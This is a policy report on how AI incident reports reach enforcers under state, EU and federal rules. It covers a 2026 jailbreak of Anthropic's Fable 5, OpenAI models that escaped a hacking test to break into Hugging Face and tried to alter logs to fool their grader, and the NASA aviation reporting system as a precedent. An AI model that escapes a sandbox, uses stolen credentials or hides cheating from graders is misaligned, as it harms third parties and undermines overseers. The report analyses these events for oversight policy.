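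For a developer that must report in all three states, the most permissive sharing rules matter most. California's 15-day reporting period gives little protection if the Illinois Attorney General has had the same facts since the third day. The Illinois act doesn't list other states' officials as permitted recipients, but New York's office could send its copy to California's Attorney General. A lawyer drafting the report should therefore assume that any enforcer in the country may read it.

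### What a prosecutor can do with a report

California exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports from its public-records law. The legislature had to justify the exemption because the state constitution protects public access to official documents. The justification in AGORA's copy of the act is that publishing these documents might endanger people or hinder officials responding to an incident, not that confidentiality would encourage developers to be frank.

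The exemption from records requests stops journalists and competitors from obtaining a report, but it does not restrict an attorney general who already has the report or can get it from another agency under a transfer clause. The attorney general can use it to decide what to investigate and quote from it in a complaint, which is normally public. The exemption also does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a party to produce the report in a lawsuit.

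Suppose a developer reports that a model deceived its monitors, and adds that engineers had switched off one of the monitors to save money. With the exemption, a newspaper that asked for the report would not receive it. With a use restriction, the attorney general could read the sentence about the monitor but could not rely on it in a penalty case. The developer's lawyers would probably worry about both readers, but only the attorney general can bring one.

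The exemptions also protect a report less once it passes to another authority. New York's exemption expressly covers reports that its office sends to other governmental entities, but it applies only to New York's own records law. A federal agency that received a copy would answer requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has different exemptions. Even within California, the legislature has its own records law, separate from the Public Records Act. The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but the provisions on employee reports are in Section 20.

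None of the California act, the Illinois act's provisions on frontier developers, or New York's section 1422 bars officials from using an incident report to penalise the developer that sent it. The California and Illinois acts also state that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law, which would make it hard for a developer to argue that the duty to report carries an unwritten immunity.

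An incident report can reveal a violation even if the developer filed it on time. In California and Illinois, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will watch every high-risk test, then mentions in an incident report that a test ran unattended over a weekend, it has obeyed the reporting rule but given the state evidence that it broke its framework. A developer with a detailed framework has more ways to incriminate itself than one that promised little.

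The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois does the same. "Large" developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The greater danger to these developers is that a report will support a suit under another law, like the one California brought against OpenAI.

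Small fines also weaken the duty to report. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine for hiding a first incident is at most $100,000. All three states require any company that trains a frontier model to report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that spent heavily on one big model could ignore the deadline without risking these particular fines.

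### What Illinois's approach may do to reports

Every Illinois report goes straight to an enforcer, so q is 1. With the figures from the earlier illustration, a developer would then lose 42 by reporting candidly and 20 by reporting vaguely, so a developer that had to report something in Illinois would choose to be vague. With separate overseers, it would lose almost the same amount either way.

California and Illinois limit how vague a developer's report can be. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that called a serious loss of control "a minor containment issue" would risk a second violation. But a short report with nothing false in it is usually safe, and the laws call for short reports.

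One advantage of Illinois's approach is that the developer knows who will read its report before writing it, and does not have to guess what an official will do later. Like the companies in Bozanic and colleagues' tax study, the developer may also be more open with others once the enforcer has the main facts. The benefit will probably be modest here, because half a page leaves out much of what a testing institute would ask about.

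New York's approach gives developers little idea of how often its office will forward their reports. The office must consider sending a report to the attorney general, but it doesn't have to send it. A cautious lawyer may assume that it will. The office would then receive less detail in reports that it never intended to pass on.

### If federal rules replace state reports

All three states let developers follow a future federal reporting standard instead of the state's. State officials must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer must then declare that it will comply with the federal standard. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

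This could change which enforcers see a report. In California and Illinois, the federal rule does not have to require reporting to the state, so a developer might report only to a federal agency, and the Illinois Attorney General would lose automatic access. New York's legislators closed this gap by requiring developers to send their federal incident reports to the state office at the same time. In each state, a developer that fails to meet the designated federal standard still violates state law, but officials will find failures harder to notice without the reports.

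### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting serious incidents. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must report incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities "as appropriate". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Their providers must report to the market supervisor in the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruption.

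A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no billion-dollar threshold, so it covers many events that the American state laws leave out. But it requires actual harm, so it excludes most near misses.

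The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025, sets out the details of Article 55 for companies that sign it. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. Signatories commit to sending a first report on a serious incident within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They then send updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should explain the chain of events and the root cause, which American developers can keep to themselves, and cover related patterns such as data on near misses.

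The Commission, which receives all this, can also fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than any of the state fines. If developers disclose less because they fear the recipient, this should be easier to see in Europe than in California, though the code's specific questions make it harder to answer briefly.

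The AI Office and national authorities also share information with each other. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. When an incident involves fundamental rights, the market authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to establishing whether the system breaks the rules.

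Article 78, on confidentiality, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and security interests, request only the data they strictly need, and delete data they no longer need for the purpose for which they obtained it. These limits are firmer than any in the state laws. But the required confidentiality also protects inspections, investigations and criminal or administrative proceedings, so it partly serves the enforcers. The article also preserves the authorities' right to exchange information with one another, and nothing in it stops them from using a developer's report against that developer.

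The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if a bilateral or multilateral arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. This condition concerns who else might see the information, so a foreign regulator could keep a report secret and still open an investigation because of it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, which the EU's cybersecurity agency would run. A company would file once, and the system would route its report to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covered reports under laws on cybersecurity, data protection and the resilience of banks and infrastructure, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. If a data breach at an AI developer was also a serious incident under the AI Act, the developer could report the breach through the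 entry point but would still report the AI incident separately. The entry point would reduce paperwork but would not necessarily give any authority information it was not already entitled to. It would also make it easier for authorities to notice when two of them were looking at the same event.

### Confidentiality terms in the federal order

The federal arrangement concerns access to models before release. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models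 for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

Section 3 makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual-property protection, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use has no equivalent in the California act or New York's section 1422, neither of which limits what officials may do with what they learn. Such a limit matters here because nobody outside the company could discover a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, so a developer has the least to fear from staying silent and the most reason to ask who will see the results.

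But the order leaves the terms to the agencies. The terms might limit only how officials use the model, for example by barring them from hacking with it, and not what agencies do with the test results. They might also bind the NSA but not the Justice Department, which would matter because Section 4 of the order tells the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose model broke into another company's network by accident may well lack the intent that such crimes require, but its lawyers would want that settled before it described the episode to a federal agency.

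Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency ignored the confidentiality terms, a developer could sue only on another legal basis, such as a signed agreement with the agency. Under Section 3, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, however, and later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

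The terms of the AI testing framework are not public. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was declining to release details. Developers that take part presumably know what they have agreed to, but companies deciding whether to join have no published promise to rely on. State officials and researchers cannot check whether the framework restricts the use of developers' information or only its publication.

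A federal agreement could also limit what California learns. The state's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract barred a developer from describing a classified test, and the test produced a critical safety incident, the contract might override the developer's duty to tell the state. Federal confidentiality would then protect the developer from state enforcers, but also keep the information from the state officials responsible for handling an emergency.

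### Referral arrangements in other countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compares 24 countries using public documents up to the end of August. It grades each country from S, the highest, to D on 22 indicators, and describes a grade of S or A as "relatively stable arrangements". Six countries received an S or A for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, one of the lowest counts in the study. Seven did so for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

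These figures don't show how many countries have formal referral arrangements, and the number could be higher or lower than six. The researchers checked whether each country had formal arrangements for referring or sharing incident information between institutions, but they combined this with notifying the public and published results only for the broader incident-reporting indicator. A country can get an A without a referral arrangement if it has an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling at least one incident. A country that has a referral arrangement but no legal duty to report gets a B.

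The count of seven has a similar problem. To get an A for cross-border work, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Two governments that had signed a detailed agreement to exchange incident reports but had never joined such an exercise would not qualify. The researchers also caution that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it, which matters for referrals because agencies often agree on them privately. Still, the study supports a weaker conclusion that most of these countries have yet to show publicly that they have an authority to receive AI incident reports or a way to pass them to another.

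### What official figures will reveal

California's emergency office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. Until these reports come out, there are no official annual totals to compare with the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing in September.

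The totals will be hard to interpret because a low number is as ambiguous as a single developer's silence. If only one or two companies report in a year, officials may also have to omit most of the detail to keep those companies anonymous.

None of the three laws requires officials to publish how many reports they passed on, or to whom. New York's and Illinois's agencies could publish this under their duty to report anything relevant to the safety of frontier models, and California's could do so voluntarily. If they don't, developers will have to estimate q from rumours and court cases. Court cases are a poor guide because the news covers reports that prosecutors quote in complaints, but not those that officials read and file away.

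## Two AI safety disclosures of 2026 and what followed

Two cases from the summer of 2026 give developers some idea of what can happen when a safety finding becomes known. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model after another company told officials about a weakness in the model's safeguards. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### How a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 reached the government

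On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials suggested telling the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on both models.

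According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon also gave officials a written report, and at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. If the government did ask, Amazon was acting as an outside evaluator and officials would have expected to hear from it; otherwise, the finding may have reached an enforcer through a chance conversation.

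A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official said that the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

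The government had seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. One person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while another told Axios only that it had not objected. Either the government's testers missed Amazon's technique or they found something similar and thought it unimportant. Either way, showing officials the model in advance did not protect Anthropic from a ban three days after launch.

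Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the decision at a House hearing in July. He said the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter telling a single company that it needs a licence. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

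When asked whether the bureau had made that evaluation itself, Kessler said that this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. This answer matters to developers that work with CAISI. CAISI cannot punish anyone, but the bureau can, and CAISI's assessments can reach it without leaving the department. Kessler did not reveal what CAISI had concluded about Fable 5 before the letter went out.

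### The dispute over how serious it was

The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's behaviour. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed the ban if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. Fox Business also reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. People close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

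Anthropic also disputed the finding's importance. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested the original and improved safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong".

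Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws and made the sort of requests defenders make every day. Dozens of other specialists signed an open letter against the controls, though most had not seen the paper.

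The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It does not rule out that more work on the same technique would have produced something worse. That may be what officials feared, but the government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared.

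Other developers would draw opposite lessons from the two accounts. If the administration's is right, a company can avoid the worst penalty by responding quickly, which gives it a reason to cooperate. If Anthropic's is right, a major product was off the market for almost three weeks because of a minor flaw that rival models shared. In the earlier model, a developer that accepted Anthropic's account would assign a high s, the cost an enforcer imposes, even to small findings.

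Amazon, not Anthropic, reported this jailbreak to the government, so the case is evidence about referral by another company and doesn't show how officials treat companies that report themselves. It shows that a company's finding can reach the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department in about a day without a formal procedure. The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409 would probably not have helped Anthropic, because they apply to access that a developer gives the government, and Amazon had tested a model already on sale.

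Officials may also have had other reasons to act. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early in the year, and the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the longer list damaged officials' trust, partly because it included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Telling officials about the additions is the closest this case comes to a self-report that hurt the developer, though officials presumably objected to the additions and not to being told about them.

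### What Anthropic agreed to share

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also announced four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with testing.
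- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and send them its reports on threats before publishing them. It will also join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

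No law required these promises, but they should not count as voluntary disclosure, because Anthropic had just spent more than two weeks negotiating an end to a ban on its best products. The administration has also made it clear that refusal has consequences. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary process. The commitments therefore show what a developer will agree to share under pressure from an enforcer. Some of them also continue work that Anthropic says it had done with the government for nearly two years.

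### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had escalated because companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one. Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

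- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** measures how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

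The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have rated highly then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. Likewise, if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably rate zero or close to it.

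A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential, so reporting it privately can lower its rating. If officials adopted the scale, developers could also report minor jailbreaks with less fear of a ban. The scale would do less to encourage reports of serious jailbreaks, which overseers most need to hear about, because a high rating would give an enforcer a stronger reason to act. The draft does not commit any government to anything, so Commerce could still ban a model over a jailbreak that its developer rated CJS-1.

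### How the Hugging Face breach came out

In the second case, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Most of the sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report, published in August, and the rest from the companies' earlier announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees a model reach the internet without permission, but the significance does not reach the leaders who later handle the July incidents |
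| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the download service's software, about a flaw that the models had exploited |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing who was behind it, and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 20 July | A day after its own security alert, OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies realise that they may be investigating the same attack |
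| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also used accounts on four other services, and announces an outside review |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and the outside reviewers publish theirs |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The later report dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the activity only after someone notified the FBI.

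It is less clear whether OpenAI itself told any authority before telling the public. Its account of the response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the affected companies, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the models' behaviour, but no regulator, emergency agency or government testing institute. OpenAI may have contacted one without saying so.

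### Whether any state law required a report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the states' shared definition of a critical safety incident, though only California's law was in force. Most of the definition's categories require a kind of harm that the breach had not caused. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers and has three elements.

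A model must first have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They might simply have used every available means to solve the task.

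The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met this condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and did not expect an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it is only indirectly connected to a future disaster on the scale the laws describe. They conclude that the laws arguably did not require a report, though the answer is uncertain. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated more firmly that California's law did not require one.

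OpenAI's August report makes the first element look stronger than it did in July. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. The attempts did not change the logs that its graders and monitors saw, and there was little evidence that the models had tried to fool human reviewers. But a lawyer could argue that an automated grader is one of the developer's controls. On the third element, OpenAI itself described the breach as a "warning shot" for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An official could cite that description, although it is not the legal test.

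If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline passed on 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI published this evidence. An official trying to determine in early August whether the company had broken the law would have had to rely on the company's own view of what had happened.

### Scrutiny after OpenAI's admission

OpenAI's first disclosure quickly led to demands for more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement and promised more (Fortune, 2026).

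In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general also made requests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded answers from OpenAI's Sam Altman (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). The next day, *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened a Senate investigation. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). California sued in November.

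None of these officials needed another agency to refer the case, because OpenAI had announced it publicly. Its openness may have given them more material to use. For example, OpenAI had revealed in August that staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but saw no need to stop it, and that the company resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding that the models had taken over the download service. Hawley criticized this kind of decision. But Alabama's subpoena came before the full report, and an AI company whose models had hacked another business would have faced investigations however little it said.

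Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience fits this warning, but nobody can compare it with a similar breach that a developer did not disclose.

OpenAI also had little chance of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face told it on 20 July that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in the investigation. OpenAI's admission is therefore not evidence of whether it would have disclosed an event that nobody else could discover.

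OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings is more informative about hidden events. In May, the models reached the internet and used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally left in public. By early July, they had administrator-level control of the download service. OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw, but apparently told no overseer about the models' behaviour. OpenAI blames poor internal escalation, so its silence is not good evidence that developers fear referrals. Even so, if OpenAI had recognised the problem in May and warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have looked for exposed credentials about six weeks before the attack.

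### Whether disclosure has changed

Many people predicted that the Fable 5 ban would have a chilling effect, mostly on products. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, security experts warned that developers might remove capabilities that defenders use. Moussouris came closer to predicting an effect on disclosure by recalling a 2013 international agreement on export controls for "intrusion software". Its wording was so broad that it threatened to delay researchers reporting flaws or responding to attacks, and negotiators spent years obtaining exemptions. That episode shows how export rules can obstruct disclosure, but in June Commerce restricted access to two models, not reports about them.

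No one appears to have documented a researcher or developer withholding a finding because of either case. This is weak evidence that none has, since someone who decides not to report a jailbreak is unlikely to say so.

The visible changes have been towards more disclosure. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also published a detailed list of the requests that the model's filters are supposed to block. Amazon kept working with Anthropic on the safeguards, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant findings. If that discourages researchers from using the HackerOne programme, submissions should fall, but outsiders will notice only if Anthropic publishes the numbers.

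OpenAI's disclosures also grew, with a short announcement in July, a full technical report in August, and a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September. The six cases it released with the framework matter more here than its account of the breach, because no victim had forced OpenAI to disclose them. OpenAI published them while it was under investigation, although a company that simply feared punishment would be expected to withhold them. One explanation is that the investigations made hidden events more likely to come out, because investigators with subpoenas can demand internal records. Pressure from customers and its own staff may have mattered too.

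OpenAI has also started to collect more evidence about itself. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. So far, this is evidence against the worry that companies facing lawsuits will keep fewer records. But OpenAI made these changes before California sued, so they don't show whether it will remain as open now that a prosecutor has used the company's own answers against it.

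## Incident databases kept by a body that cannot punish

A pilot who descends too early and narrowly misses a hill has information that could save other pilots, but the agency best placed to spread the warning can also suspend the pilot's licence. Since 1976, the United States has dealt with this conflict by having NASA, the space agency, collect pilots' reports, remove the names and share the rest. Very few people ever find out who was involved in an incident.

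### Why pilots distrusted the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes US flying rules and punishes people who break them. On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2016), the FAA knew about the United flight, but nobody had a way to share the crew's experience with other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA recalls that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

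The FAA announced its own reporting programme in April 1975. According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that reproduces the agency's official chronology, pilots and controllers who reported promptly would escape discipline, except in cases involving accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The airline pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports.

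*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traced the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had contributed to it believed the agency had manipulated some of the data and left some out. Most aviation organisations therefore opposed the new programme. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to let NASA run it, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened the following April. The FAA still pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and handles the reports.

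Reports increased about tenfold after NASA took over, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites. The FAA's and NASA's programmes both offered immunity with similar exceptions, so having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA probably mattered a great deal. However, NASA also promised anonymity, and organisations that had opposed the FAA's programme urged their members to take part in NASA's.

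### What NASA does with a report

Eisenbraun described how NASA handled reports in the system's early years:

1. The reporter fills in a form that has a detachable strip for a name and contact details.
2. A pilot or a lawyer with aviation experience checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with a copy to the FAA. These are the only reports that leave NASA with a name attached. NASA does not look for breaches of the FAA's rules.
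3. An analyst looks for urgent dangers and may telephone the reporter to ask for details. About 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
4. The analyst sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes anything else that could identify them. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours of receiving the report.
5. Staff enter the de-identified account in a database, which they search for patterns, and destroy the original after 45 days.

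NASA therefore knows who the reporter is for a few days and can ask questions during that time. It could not do this if it never collected names.

When reports reveal a hazard that someone can fix, NASA issues an alert. One pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night followed a controller's directions at 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there. The FAA didn't need to know who was flying to make the change.

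### The waiver of penalties

Even when a pilot's name is removed from a report, the FAA can learn about the incident through radar or a witness, so the agency also waives penalties for people who report. At first, a report filed by anyone within five days protected everyone involved in the incident.

The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver in 1979. He complained that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Defenders of the waiver replied that abuse was rare. The system's managers checked about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found that someone had filed a report in only 175 of the cases. A congressman who examined the blocked cases found that in about 28% of them the FAA had missed the 45-day deadline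 for asking NASA.

The two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only the person who files the report, and only if they file within 10 days. According to Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy*, the violation must also be inadvertent and not criminal, and a pilot can use the waiver only once every five years. When the waiver applies, the FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it cannot impose a penalty. The FAA also adopted a rule against using the reports in disciplinary cases unless they concern crimes or accidents. It may not ask NASA for information that could identify anyone involved, and NASA may not provide it.

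In the earlier model, NASA's handling of names brings q, the chance of a referral, close to zero for ordinary mistakes. With the waiver, only pilots who don't report risk a penalty. A pilot whose mistake nobody saw gains little from the waiver, but can warn others at almost no risk.

The system probably loses few reports because of the exceptions. Investigators usually hear about an accident anyway, and people who commit serious crimes seldom describe them to a government agency.

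### More reports than the staff could use

The designers of the US aviation reporting system expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports later reached about 32,000 a year, mostly from pilots. There were 94,302 in 2017, and NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* counts more than 2 million since 1976. By the time Eisenbraun wrote, NASA had handled over 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

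About 70% of the early reports contained information about human error, and a NASA official testified that people often admitted mistakes they had told nobody else about. Bond was less impressed. The FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from the system, and in six out of ten incidents involving human error, an observer or another third party filed the report. But the directors worked for an agency that wanted to end the waiver, and the Las Vegas case suggests that they had missed some things.

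A large number of reports can also overwhelm the people who read them. Get the Flick quotes a trade newsletter from 2000 that said only about 30% of some 35,000 annual reports entered the database, and blamed budget cuts. The FAA controlled that budget, so although it was the enforcer and never saw reporters' names, it could still influence how much anyone learned from the reports. An AI database that received even a fraction of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing in September would need far more analysts than one built for the rare incidents that state law covers.

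### What happened when immunity ended

The FAA had already tried immunity without a third party. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), a circular to pilots, the agency explained that many people had not reported near collisions because they feared punishment. From January 1968, it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation. It would also withhold the details from the public on request.

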